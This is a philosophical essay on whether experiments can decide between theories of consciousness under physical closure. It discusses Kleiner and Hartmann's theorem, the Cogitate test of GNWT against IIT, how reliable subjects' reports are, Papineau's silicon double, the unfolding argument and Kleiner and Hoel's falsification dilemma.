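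Line 4 of the proof places both theories' physical events inside P_P, so it requires both theories to be accurate about those events, not just to defer to physics about them. The theorem then amounts to the claim that two theories agree about what is on the disk if both are right about it, which is true but unsurprising.

On this reading the theorem also covers fewer theories than Kleiner and Hartmann say. It doesn't apply to GNWT if GNWT includes the prediction of a second prefrontal burst, which Ferrante and colleagues mostly failed to find. If closure requires only deference, GNWT satisfies it, but line 4 fails because the burst is missing from P_P. Neither reading gives a reason to think the experiment could not have favoured one theory over another.

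Kleiner and Hartmann's reply, which they give for weakly emergentist theories, is that such errors don't matter as long as all the theories share one underlying account of physical events. The results are then "the same as if any other theory were true". This makes most sense if "theory" means only the part that assigns experiences to physical states. One can state a theorem about that part directly. Treat a theory as a pair (P, *f*), where P is an account of physical events, true or false, and *f* is a rule that assigns experiences to them. The data depend only on P:

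O_(P, *f*) = d_M(P)

Another theory that combines the same P with a different rule *g* allows exactly the same data. This version of the argument needs no map into natural science, and neither theory has to be right about the brain.

Theory A and Theory B are such a pair once supporters of both accept the recordings. If supporters of Theory B had predicted that region B would be active only on "seen" trials, they could have dropped that prediction and kept their rule.

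Kleiner and Hartmann are right that data alone can't decide between two rules attached to the same physical account. But this undermines existing experiments less than they suggest, because researchers usually test a rule together with predictions about the brain that the theory's supporters find natural. If those predictions keep failing, the theory becomes harder to believe, even if its supporters can save the rule each time.

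### Whether a theory determines what is on the disk

Theory A is about a region of the cortex and implies nothing about hard disks. If P_A contains only events in region A, then d_D returns the empty set. Theory A would then allow no results, so any result would count against it. Line 3 prevents this by requiring each theory to include the device. Kleiner and Hartmann justify this requirement by arguing that a theory without the device would rule out the conditions that make the experiment possible.

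The reason given shows only that a theory must allow for the disk, not that it must determine what is stored on it. Someone can accept that there is a disk in the laboratory without having a view on how its regions are magnetised. Their description is then compatible with the disk holding any file. Adding the rest of the physical facts would narrow the possibilities, perhaps to one. A larger set of events can therefore allow different data from a smaller one even if both include the device, so the containment condition fails.

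The condition holds if the smaller set already specifies the magnetisation of every region that matters. Kleiner and Hartmann seem to assume this when they write that a set containing all the events needed for the device "thus determines the data stored on" it. If they insisted that the disk's presence includes its magnetisation, Theory A would include a particular file that nobody could derive from the theory.

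A better defence is to let supporters of each theory use natural science. Theory A is compatible with everything in P_P, so its supporters can add all of P_P to it and derive the file. Supporters of Theory B can derive the same file in the same way. Both derivations rely entirely on natural science. This establishes that a theory of consciousness that obeys closure adds nothing to what natural science implies about the disk, which seems correct.

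Yet researchers add more than natural science to a theory, because they also infer experiences from reports. In *Falsification and consciousness*, by Kleiner and Erik Hoel, one data set *o* yields both the theory's prediction, pred(*o*), and the researcher's inference, inf(*o*).

In the two-region experiment, *o* is the same file for everyone. The researcher predicts from Theory A that the woman saw red on 50 trials, and from Theory B that she saw it on 70. The researcher then infers from her key presses that she saw red on exactly the 50 trials predicted from Theory A. Theory A passes the test and Theory B fails it, although O_A and O_B are identical. This difference can't appear in the proof, because O_T contains only data and not the experiences that anyone infers from them.

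In a 2019 footnote, Kleiner considered a roughly similar reply: what the data mean depends on which psychophysical law is true, and one could work out the correct law from that meaning. Kleiner thought it unclear how this would work, or what an experiment would contribute. In the two-region case, at least, the experiment clearly contributes something, since nobody knew beforehand that region B would be active on 20 trials where she pressed "not seen". But the result counts against Theory B only if the researcher's inference is sound, which the experiment doesn't show.

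### Temperature and life

If the proof works for consciousness, it seems to work for other things too. Suppose one biologist defines life by metabolism and another by reproduction. A mule metabolises but normally can't reproduce. Both biologists accept the same account of every molecule in the mule, so they expect the same data from any experiment on it, and no experiment will settle whether it is alive. The two probably just mean different things by "life", and nobody would conclude that biologists have to give up closure.

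Some physicalists might say the same about regions A and B. That is harder to accept, because it seems that on each of those 20 trials the patch either looked red to the woman or didn't.

Kleiner and Hartmann state in a footnote that their result doesn't apply to theories of temperature or life, but they argue for this only in the case of temperature. They first argue that experiments on temperature belong to thermodynamics, which covers heat and other large-scale quantities but not microscopic particles. Physicists then connect temperature with particles by showing how thermodynamics reduces to statistical physics.

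Their second point is that in statistical physics the microscopic state itself depends on temperature. For a system in equilibrium with its surroundings, the probability of a microscopic state *i* with energy E_i is

p_i = e^(−E_i/*k*T) / Z,

where *k* is a constant, T is the temperature and Z, known as the partition function, is the sum of e^(−E_i/*k*T) over all the states. Because T appears in the formula, Kleiner and Hartmann argue that anyone who changes the theory of how temperature depends on particles has to change these probabilities as well. Rival theories of temperature would then never share a single account of physical events.

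This second point is doubtful. The theory that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms could have a rival on which temperature is proportional to their average speed. Supporters of the two theories can agree about how every atom moves. They can even agree on the formula, because a supporter of the speed theory can deny that T in it is the temperature.

Physicists can still show that the speed theory is wrong by putting a container of helium in contact with a container of argon and waiting until heat stops flowing between them. The two gases are then at the same temperature. Their atoms have the same average kinetic energy, but the helium atoms, which are about ten times lighter, move roughly three times as fast on average.

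Both sides could have expected these measurements, so by Kleiner and Hartmann's definition the experiment doesn't distinguish their theories. The speed theory fails because of a principle both sides accept: two bodies have the same temperature if no heat flows between them when they touch. This is closer to the first point in the footnote. Physicists could compare temperatures long before they knew how temperature was related to atoms.

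Researchers who study consciousness need a principle that serves the same purpose, and the obvious candidate is that people mostly report what they experience. This principle is less secure than the one about heat, because a person can see red and press the wrong key, whereas a quantity that differed between two gases in thermal equilibrium could not be temperature.

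## What experiments on consciousness actually assume

Ferrante and colleagues in the Cogitate Consortium tested the workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT). While recording participants' brain activity, they didn't ask them what they were experiencing. Participants pressed a button when a particular face, object or symbol appeared, and otherwise only looked. The experiment still relies on the report-reliability assumption, that people's reports mostly match what they experience, but it is easy to miss where the assumption comes in.

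### How the Cogitate experiment worked

The consortium used three recording methods because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 participants, tracks blood flow and shows where activity occurs, but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102 participants, picks up the brain's magnetic fields almost instantly but gives only a rough location. The other 34 participants were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes are fast and precise, but surgeons placed them according to the patients' medical needs.

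Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the design in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results. Supporters of both theories, among them Stanislas Dehaene for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory (IIT), had agreed on the predictions. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they adjusted their methods on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

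In each block of trials, participants looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Faces and objects were then relevant to the task, while letters and letter-like shapes were not. In other blocks, this was reversed. An irrelevant image requires no decision or button press, so the brain activity that follows it is less likely to come from deciding or responding.

| Theory | Prediction | What the team found |
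|---|---|---|
| GNWT | Prefrontal activity reveals an image's category and its orientation | Category yes; orientation no, apart from a weak trace in MEG |
| IIT | Prefrontal activity adds no information to what the back of the cortex reveals | Held |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex responds 0.3–0.5 seconds after an image appears, and again after it vanishes | 123 of 655 electrodes responded when an image appeared; none showed the predicted double response |
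| IIT | The back of the cortex stays active, and keeps information about the image, for as long as it lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active; information about category lasted, but a face's orientation faded after half a second |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects | Not on the planned measure; yes on a second, exploratory one |
| IIT | Those areas stay synchronised with the early visual cortex for as long as the image lasts | Any synchrony was brief |

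To find out what information about an image a region carries, the team trained a program to guess from the recordings what a person was looking at. The program told faces from objects more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70% of the time with prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would give 50%. It couldn't tell from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was turned, although participants could presumably see this. If the workspace broadcasts everything a person experiences, the prefrontal activity should have carried the orientation too.

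The missing second response is harder for GNWT's supporters to dismiss. The same analysis found a double response in ten visual cortex electrodes, so it could detect one. A later search with looser criteria found one prefrontal electrode that responded both times, but it did so after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than GNWT predicts.

The evidence for IIT's worst result is weaker. The team could easily have missed some synchrony in the early visual cortex, where only 12 electrodes lay, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's supporters also suggest that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, but they had agreed to the frequencies in advance.

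### How theories that defer to science can disagree

Each prediction in the table is about a physical event. A physiologist with no interest in consciousness could have guessed at all the outcomes, and nobody knew enough about the brain to work them out beforehand. Supporters of both theories defer to natural science, but they made different guesses about what it would find.

Kleiner and Hartmann's argument therefore had no force before the recordings came in. It applies only once both sides have accepted them.

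It takes another step to get from a recording to a conclusion about experience. In the case of the missing response, the reasoning seems to be this:

1. When an image vanishes, the participant's experience changes.
2. According to GNWT, an experience changes only when the workspace updates, and this involves a burst of prefrontal activity.
3. There was no such burst.
4. Therefore GNWT is wrong, or at least wrong about what the prefrontal cortex does.

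The electrode recordings support the third line but can't support the first, which Ferrante and colleagues assume when they call the result "especially surprising given the change in conscious experience". That assumption is reasonable, and the team also confirmed in a separate experiment, which included a surprise memory test, that people were conscious of the images, including those irrelevant to the task. But a person's answers in such an experiment are reports. Someone determined to save GNWT could make the odd claim that the participants never experienced the image vanishing and only believed afterwards that they had, and no recording contradicts this.

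### What would change without closure

If the consortium had believed that ontological closure is false and that a non-physical mind occasionally makes a neuron fire, its researchers could have used the same images, electrodes and statistics. The recordings would have included any extra firing along with the rest. The researchers would still have had to assume that their amplifiers and hard disks respond to signals in a regular way, but that assumption concerns only the equipment.

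For example, David Chalmers, one of the paper's authors, also co-authored the theory that consciousness plays a part in quantum collapse. He and his co-authors could agree on how long to show a face without him having to give up that theory or anyone else having to accept it.

Accepting causal closure doesn't settle whether a recorded burst of brain activity is the basis of an experience. If experiences had effects of their own, the burst might be one of those effects. Researchers who accept closure still have to consider that it might come from forming a memory or making a decision. Ferrante and colleagues mention this as a weakness of the field's usual method, which compares trials on which people see something with trials on which they don't.

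Epistemic closure is a condition on theories, so dropping it would allow theories on which experience changes what neurons do. To test one of these, researchers would need a baseline prediction of the neurons' behavior from neuroscience alone, so that they could look for departures from it. The consortium had no such baseline. It compared the recordings with the pattern each theory predicted and with statistical models that belonged to neither theory. Without epistemic closure, researchers would have more theories to test and some new analyses to run, but they could keep all their existing analyses.

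The Cogitate procedure suggests that experimenters can leave open whether the physical is causally closed and rely on people's reports being mostly true. They would then not have to choose between rejecting closure and doubting their own conclusions, the two options Kleiner and Hartmann offer.

It is hard to tell from researchers' writing whether they accept closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* states that consciousness "pervasively influences human behavior". That could be a tacit rejection of closure, but an identity theorist would say the same thing and mean that certain brain states influence behaviour. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024) writes in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness* that most people in the field believe consciousness can be "naturalized", which he explains as depending "in some substantial way" on the brain.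 Epiphenomenalists believe that too, and so do most interactionists, since they know that head injuries can affect consciousness. Researchers could therefore agree that consciousness depends on the brain and still disagree about closure.

### Counting true reports

Much more would change if researchers gave up the report-reliability assumption. In the earlier example, a woman looks at a faint red patch 100 times. According to Theory A, seeing red is activity in region A, while according to Theory B it is activity in region B. In a new version of this example, region A is active on exactly the 50 trials she reports as "seen", while region B is active on 25 of those and 25 of the others.

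| Trials | Region A | Region B | Her report | If Theory A is right | If Theory B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Active | Active | "Seen" | True | True |
| 25 | Active | Quiet | "Seen" | True | False |
| 25 | Quiet | Active | "Not seen" | True | False |
| 25 | Quiet | Quiet | "Not seen" | True | True |

Supporters of both theories accept the recordings and the key presses. They also agree that she saw red 50 times, but they disagree about which 50. All 100 of her reports are true if Theory A is right, but only 50 are if Theory B is right, about as many as she would get by guessing at random.

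Nothing in the table says that a theory should make her reports true. That comes from the researcher. Let *r* be the probability that any one report is true, and suppose that mistakes on different trials are independent of each other. For a researcher who settles on a value of *r* before seeing the recordings, they favour Theory A over Theory B by a factor of

*r*¹⁰⁰ / (*r*⁵⁰(1 − *r*)⁵⁰) = (*r* / (1 − *r*))⁵⁰.

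If *r* is 0.5, the factor is 1 and the experiment is no evidence either way. The factor is about 7 if *r* is 0.51, and more than 600 million if *r* is 0.6. So if there are many trials, researchers only have to assume that people's reports of their experiences are somewhat better than chance, not that they are nearly infallible. If *r* were below 0.5, the same recordings would favour Theory B.

These large numbers depend on the mistakes being independent, and a supporter of Theory B has a good reason to deny that they are. Perhaps region A controls her finger and region B is where she sees red. All 50 mistakes would then have one cause, and the later ones would add little evidence to the first few. Let *q* be the prior probability that region A completely controls her reports, given that Theory B is right. The recordings then favour Theory A by a factor of at most 1/*q*, which is a hundred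 if *q* is one in a hundred.

That is still good evidence, but it stops being evidence once we have a complete account of her brain. When both sides know that region A controls her finger, *q* is 1 and so is the factor, because supporters of either theory would expect exactly the same key presses. Supporters of Theory B who accept this have to conclude that her reports don't show what she sees, and the only remaining objection to Theory B is that this conclusion is hard to believe.

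### Why trust the reports?

Light, neurons and muscles are enough to explain every key press. If experience adds nothing to these causes, why should anyone expect the presses to match it?

Researchers can check whether a person's responses match what is on the screen. Ferrante and colleagues required most participants to detect at least 80% of the targets, and excluded two people from the MEG data for falling short of their standards. They couldn't check responses against experiences in the same way. Kleiner and Hartmann note that some researchers try to avoid reports by measuring pupil size or involuntary eye movements, or by making people choose between two answers even if they think they are guessing. But someone first had to link a certain eye movement to a certain experience, and it is hard to see how they could have done that without asking people what they saw.

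*The measurement of consciousness*, which presents a framework meant to be compatible with closure, lists "consciousness cannot vary independently of our measurement of it" as an assumption that a science of consciousness has to make. It also notes that computers and other systems we don't normally think of as conscious can produce reports. The assumption therefore has to be about certain reporters rather than reports in general. Whether it can be justified further depends on what one thinks experience is.

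An identity theorist can say that the experience of red is a brain state and that this brain state causes the report, which makes the report evidence of the experience. This answers the general worry that experience does nothing, but it doesn't help much with regions A and B. Theory B could also be an identity theory. If the experience of red is activity in region B, it is physical but still has no influence on the subject's finger. The identity theorist knows that experiences can cause reports, but to know that this report came from this experience, she would already have to know which region's activity the experience is.

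A functionalist has a stronger answer. If seeing red is the state that red things cause and that leads people to say "red", then activity in region B isn't seeing red, because it doesn't lead her to say anything in particular. Her reports can still be wrong when she is tired or lying, but they can't be wrong half the time under good conditions, since a state with so little connection to them wouldn't count as seeing red.

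If researchers rely on the functionalist's answer when they test IIT against GNWT, they give GNWT an advantage, because that answer defines seeing in a way that guarantees a link with reports. GNWT's supporters can easily accept this definition, since they think that information becomes conscious when it is available for speech and decisions. IIT's supporters have no reason to accept it, because they think that experience depends on the causal structure of a network, whatever the network does for the rest of the brain.

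An epiphenomenalist holds that the report and the experience have a common cause in the brain, and so needs a law that connects experiences of red to whatever controls the report, or to something that reliably accompanies it. The subject's reports are all true if the law connects these experiences to region A, but half are false if it connects them to region B. The epiphenomenalist can't use the reliability of the reports to show which law holds and then use that law to show that the reports are reliable.

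So the identity theorist and the epiphenomenalist are in a similar position. Both can explain why reports would be reliable if the right theory of consciousness connects experience to the processes that produce reports, but neither can show from their general view of the mind that it does.

All three can use a more modest justification, which starts from clear cases. The woman says she sees the patch when it is bright, and says she doesn't when the screen is blank. Suppose region B is quiet on half of the bright trials and active on half of the blank ones. A supporter of Theory B would have to say that she often sees nothing while describing a bright red patch and sees red while reporting a blank screen, which hardly anyone would believe.

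The researcher could also take the woman's place in the scanner and compare her own reports with her own experiences. Kleiner and Hartmann reply that she would have to communicate her introspective findings physically before they could count as a scientific result. They are right, and in a closed world physical events also determine what she says about her introspection. But if she can't trust her belief that she saw a bright red patch a second ago, that is a more serious problem than being unable to choose between two theories of consciousness.

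This is enough to justify the assumption for bright patches. The justification is weaker for faint ones, because people may be unsure what they saw, and hesitant reports may come from different processes than confident ones. Researchers often rely on the assumption where it is least justified, because they use faint or very brief images to compare seen and unseen trials under the same conditions.

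The Cogitate experiment used clear images in the middle of the screen, so it needed only the safest version. But without trials in which people failed to see the image, the recordings can't show which activity belongs to seeing and which would have occurred anyway. Ferrante and colleagues accept that critics may say they studied the processing of images rather than consciousness. They answer that they wanted to challenge two theories, not to find the brain processes that go with consciousness. That answer seems fair for the failed predictions, because if a process is missing while people plainly see something, they don't need it to see. It works less well for the predictions that held.

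### Do the tests reach the theories' core claims?

In September 2023, a group of researchers posted a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the Cogitate experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of the theory, which seems to imply that even plants might be slightly conscious (The New York Times, 2025). *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper with more than a hundred contributors, sets out the argument at greater length.

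They take IIT's core claim to be that phi, the amount of integrated information in any system, measures how conscious that system is. Calculating phi for a brain would require working out how every component constrains the brain's past and future states, at every scale from quantum events to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. So far, people have calculated it exactly only for idealised systems with a few parts, such as small grids of logic gates. According to IIT, some of these grids are conscious even when all the relevant gates are inactive.

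The experiments cited in support of IIT measure other things. Some measure the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, which is more uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Klincewicz and colleagues accept this finding but point out that many theories predict it, and that nearly any sensible measure of complexity would show it. They want a measure that follows directly from IIT's mathematics, as the velocity of a pendulum follows from the equation for its swing.

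They also say that calculating phi for a brain is impossible "in principle", which seems too strong, because their reason is the size of the calculation, and a calculation too long for any computer still has an answer. But they are right that it can't be done in practice. Nobody has measured phi in a person, so nobody has checked whether it rises and falls with what people report.

They regard GNWT as testable by comparing people's reports with recordings of their brains. If someone reports being conscious of an image, but the network that is supposed to broadcast it contains no information about it, that counts against GNWT. This test is reasonable, but it depends on the report being true. A recording can show whether a brain broadcasts information, but it can't establish GNWT's core claim that broadcasting is what makes the information conscious.

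GNWT's advantage is in measurement. Researchers can roughly measure broadcasting and compare it with reports, which they can't yet do with phi. But even if the two sides agreed on every physical fact about a brain, including its phi, they couldn't use a recording to establish either that phi is consciousness or that broadcasting is.

IIT's supporters reject the charge. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue that IIT explains the presence and quality of consciousness in objective, testable terms. They see the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a matter of computation and function. The New York Times quotes them as saying that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine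 the charge critically and look for lessons from the dispute that might help the field.

Hendren (2026), in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, describes IIT's core claim as an identity between an experience and a causal structure, so a test of that claim would have to test the identity. When chemists say that water is H₂O, they usually treat H₂O as more fundamental. IIT's supporters start from experience instead, because each of us is certain that it exists and has to infer everything else. That certainty may be a good reason to begin a theory with experience, but it doesn't help test the identity, because a woman can be certain that she sees red without being certain which causal structure her experience is identical to.

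In *A construct-first approach to consciousness science*, Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard propose that researchers stop comparing whole theories and instead study the main concepts that each theory's central assumptions rely on, setting aside its auxiliary hypotheses. This could clarify what "broadcasting" or "integration" amounts to in a brain. But if a theory respects closure, researchers can't set aside all of its auxiliary hypotheses. The claim that broadcasting is experience doesn't predict what an electrode will record until someone adds where the broadcasting takes place and when the person has the experience.

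The same additions can also make it unclear which theory a result is about. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that some higher-order theories share GNWT's prediction about the prefrontal cortex, because they hold that it supplies the content of what people see. The failure to find orientation there counts against those theories too. If the team had found it, the result would have supported both GNWT and those higher-order theories, without showing whether people see a face because their brains broadcast it or because their brains represent their own state of seeing it.

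### When the design predicts the result

Itay Yaron, Liad Mudrik and two colleagues analysed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in terms of one or more of four leading theories. According to Medical Xpress (2022), an algorithm could predict with 80% success which theory an experiment would support from the researchers' choices of method alone. For example, experiments on GNWT tended to use words and numbers. Experiments on recurrent processing theory, which says that people see something once higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, tended to use simple striped patches.

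This could be a sign of bias, or the theories could be about different aspects of consciousness, so that their supporters naturally study different things. Mudrik (2025) and her co-authors, who support five different theories between them, weaken the second explanation. They write that their theories all try to explain the mechanisms behind conscious experience, and that many of them address what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes. If the theories are about the same thing, the close link between the choice of method and the answer is more worrying.

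One explanation for the finding is that researchers choose images and tasks likely to bring out the process their theory is about. A task that requires a spoken answer, for instance, will involve the parts of the brain that plan speech, whether or not those parts have anything to do with seeing. This is simpler than the explanation Kleiner and Hartmann's argument might suggest, which is that people tend to find what they expect if data can't separate the theories.

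In the Cogitate experiment, both sides had to accept the design before anyone saw the data, and both got results they didn't want. This is some evidence that the pattern in the earlier experiments came from how researchers designed them. If closure made all experiments on consciousness uninformative, it would be surprising for an agreement about method to make such a difference.

### Silent and silenced neurons

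Another collaboration, INTREPID, has planned an experiment that comes closer to IIT's core claim. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), the project investigates whether consciousness depends only on active brain cells or whether inactive ones also contribute. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* describes a comparison between IIT and two theories based on the idea that the brain predicts its inputs. The researchers will use behavioural tests, recordings, brain imaging and optogenetics, a technique for switching genetically modified neurons on or off with light.

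According to IIT, an inactive neuron still belongs to the causal structure that makes up an experience, as long as it is able to fire. So if researchers disable neurons that weren't going to fire anyway, the experience should change. If experience depends only on which neurons are active, it should stay the same.

Suppose someone could disable the silent neurons of the woman in the scanner. Those neurons were sending no signals, so she would give the same report, just as she would if researchers weakened connections without changing any neuron's firing. IIT's supporters could say that her experience changed and that she had no way of telling anyone. But if her reports are reliable, her experience did not change and IIT is wrong, so this argument against IIT depends entirely on the assumption that her reports are reliable.

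If her report did change, researchers would need to check whether the "silent" neurons were really silent before treating the change as support for IIT, or even as evidence against closure. A neuron that fires only now and then still sends a few signals, and any theorist would expect their loss to have effects. The light might also warm the tissue, or a silenced neuron might affect its neighbours electrically without firing. These would all be physical differences, and physiologists might learn something new from some of them.

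To get evidence against closure, researchers would have to go much further and find neurons that fired differently despite receiving exactly the same physical inputs as before. IIT doesn't predict this, since its supporters leave the laws of neuroscience as they are. A changed report would therefore puzzle them too, as they would need to explain how the change in her experience affected her finger's movement.

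Reports are harder to interpret in research on animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can reach far more neurons in a mouse than in a person, and can switch them off more precisely. But a mouse can only respond with a movement, often one it has learned to make for a reward, and no researcher can take the mouse's place to check whether the movement matches what it sees.

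## Systems built differently that give the same reports

Papineau accepts closure and still thinks experiments can find out a great deal about consciousness. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he argues that people's reports allow researchers to rule out many accounts of what an experience is, but will always leave several that no experiment can tell apart. Without reports, research can't begin. For example, researchers can set vervet monkeys tasks and record from their brains without learning whether the monkeys feel anything.

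### Papineau's silicon double

Suppose researchers want to know which brain property is identical to pain. They look for one that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever people deny it. Activity that occurs only with stabbing pains is absent when someone reports a dull ache, so it isn't necessary for pain. Activity that occurs with both pain and the feeling of heat is present when someone feels warm and denies being in pain, so it isn't sufficient.

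People who take morphine for an existing pain say they still feel it but that it no longer bothers them. This counts against identifying pain with whatever activity makes people distressed.

Suppose this research has identified a physical property P that matches people's reports of pain perfectly. P depends on the carbon chemistry of human brains. It also realises a structure S, a pattern of causes and effects that something made of another material could share. In humans, S is present whenever P is, so S matches the reports equally well.

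To separate the two, researchers would need a creature that had S without P, since nothing can have P without S. Papineau imagines a silicon double of a human being, with the same structure but different chemistry. The double feels pain from a pinprick if pain is S, but not if pain is P.

The researchers ask the double whether it is in pain, and it says "I am in pain". They knew beforehand that it would say this, because its structure produces the same words as a human's whether or not it feels anything. To believe it, they would have to assume that pain is S, which is what they wanted to find out.

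Theorists also have many structures to choose from, since they can describe a brain in terms of its physiology, its neurons or its computations. The same difficulty affects theories in which an experience depends on a person's history with their surroundings. A duplicate of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would have no such history but would give the same reports.

Papineau doubts that philosophers can settle the matter by argument instead. Closure rules out only properties that are independent of the physical, and S is not independent of it. One could still follow Kim and hold that only strictly physical properties have the causal power that pain has, but closure doesn't require this view.

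### Why other people's reports count

If the double's words prove nothing, why should another human's words prove anything? Papineau's answer relies on closure, his main reason for thinking that experiences are physical. If they are, creatures alike in every relevant physical respect have the same experiences. Normal humans are alike in these respects when they look at a ripe tomato, so it looks the same to all of them.

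He accepts that this justification has limits. If surgeons replaced the pain mechanisms in someone's brain with silicon parts of the same structure, that person's reports would be as useless as the double's for deciding between P and S. Similarly, if men's and women's brains turned out to perform the same computations for pain with different arrangements of neurons, women could take other women's reports at face value, but not men's.

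Kleiner and Hartmann hold that accepting closure casts doubt on what researchers conclude from their experiments, while Papineau treats closure as the reason to trust the reports on which those conclusions depend. But his argument shows only that another person's reports are as good as one's own.

In the earlier example, region B of a woman's visual cortex was active on 20 trials on which she pressed "not seen". A researcher with a similar brain who took her place would press the same keys. The researcher can't infer from closure whether she saw red on those trials without noticing, so she still has to assume that reports mostly match experiences.

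The argument also doesn't really depend on physicalism. An epiphenomenalist who thinks that laws of nature connect brain states with experiences can equally conclude that people with similar brains have similar experiences.

### Vague concepts

The question of whether the silicon double is in pain seems to have an answer that nobody can discover. Papineau thinks it has no answer, because our concept of pain is vague.

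He borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block about a traditional Arctic word for whale oil. People later began to use a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. Their earlier use of the word had not settled whether it meant a substance with a certain origin or anything with that appearance and use. Someone who knew where both oils came from, what they were made of and how they worked would not be missing a further fact about whether the new one was "really" whale oil.

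Papineau infers that the concept of pain is vague from what determines its reference, not merely from the fact that nobody can answer the question. On his account, people form the concept from their own pains, and what it refers to depends on what it tracks among humans. P and S are present in exactly the same humans at the same times, so nothing has ever determined which of them the concept refers to. He thinks it seems otherwise because people can't help imagining pain as something over and above both.

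This is harder to accept for consciousness in general than for pain. Papineau says that the double "definitely feels as it does", and that the only vague question is whether that feeling is similar enough to human pain to count as pain. But anything that feels some way is conscious, so he seems to concede that the double is conscious. He replies that even the phrase "like something to be" draws no sharp line between cats, slugs, plants and stones. His position is consistent, but most people are more certain that there either is or isn't something it is like to be the double than of any theory about what concepts track.

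His conclusion also applies only to properties that always occur together in humans. He thinks it extends to the choice between theories based on higher-order thoughts and theories based on attention. Researchers can investigate whether one of those processes ever occurs without the other in a human brain, as happened with regions A and B on those 20 trials.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use a similar idea against "causal structure theories", which identify consciousness with the way the parts of a system act on one another. These include integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory. According to both, consciousness requires feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, so a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, is never conscious.

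Mathematicians have proved that both feedforward networks and networks with feedback can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. So for any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that gives practically the same outputs for the same inputs, though it often needs many more neurons. One way to build it is to replace the feedback loop with copies of the network in a row, each passing its results to the next. If signals go round the loop ten times, an engineer can use ten copies. Doerig and colleagues call this "unfolding", and note that programmers have used both kinds of network to play Atari video games better than people do.

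Their argument has four premises.

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on subjects' reports.
2. Any system with feedback has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

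If a supporter of IIT accepts that the unfolded system may be conscious, IIT is false. If she insists that it isn't conscious, even though it answers every question as a conscious person would, no experiment could show that she is right, so IIT is outside science.

Suppose surgeons replace the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that produces the same outputs as the original tissue for the same inputs. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she still says things like "I hear the drizzle of the rain". A magnetic pulse wouldn't reveal the difference, because the pulse is also an input, and the implant would respond to it as the original tissue would have.

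An engineer could also do the reverse by inserting a part with very high phi, IIT's measure of consciousness, into a feedforward network and adding another part that undoes its effect on the signal, so that the outputs would stay the same. With the right insert, the system could, according to IIT, be smelling ham while it reported seeing a cat.

Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories such as global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) from their argument. A feedforward network can still broadcast information by copying it from layer to layer so that other parts of the system can read it. They conclude that scientists should describe consciousness in terms of "what it does, and not how it does it".

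They also allow that phi may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. Brains have limited space and energy, so they use feedback to process information efficiently, and this processing happens to correlate with being awake. Measures related to phi could therefore distinguish waking from sleep even if IIT is false.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel extend the problem to almost every theory. They split the data *o* from a trial into the internal data behind the prediction, o_i, such as a brain scan, and the report data behind the inference, o_r, such as key presses. They then make two assumptions:

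- **Minimal information.** For any data, there are other possible data from which the theory predicts an entirely different experience.
- **Independence.** Researchers could in principle find or build systems that combine any internal data with any report.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Take any system, with data *o*, internal data o_i and report o_r.
2. By the first assumption, there are other internal data, o_i′, from which the theory predicts an entirely different experience.
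3. By independence, some second system has the internal data o_i′ but gives the same report o_r. Call its data *o*′.
4. The reports are the same, so researchers infer the same experience: inf(*o*) = inf(*o*′).
5. The predictions have nothing in common: pred(*o*) ∩ pred(*o*′) = ∅.
6. The inferred experience therefore fails to match the prediction for at least one of the two systems.

Kleiner and Hoel argue that for every possible report, a second system could give the same report while the theory predicts a different experience, so either the theory is false or researchers' inferences from reports are always wrong. The second system could be an unfolded network or a computer with a completely different design. Their argument also covers functionalist theories, which Doerig and colleagues exempt from theirs.

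A theorist could try to avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports. Kleiner and Hoel call the two strictly dependent if the report data always determine the internal data, so that o_i = f(o_r). Behaviourism is the clearest case, because it identifies being in pain with behaving as if in pain, so its predictions can never conflict with the behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel prove that any theory with strict dependence is either already false or unfalsifiable, since researchers could evaluate it by listing the possible data, without running the experiment.

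They suggest that GNWT may have this problem too, if the theory is that people are conscious of whatever information they can report. But researchers test GNWT by looking for broadcasting in brain recordings, and they might not find it even when someone reports seeing something.

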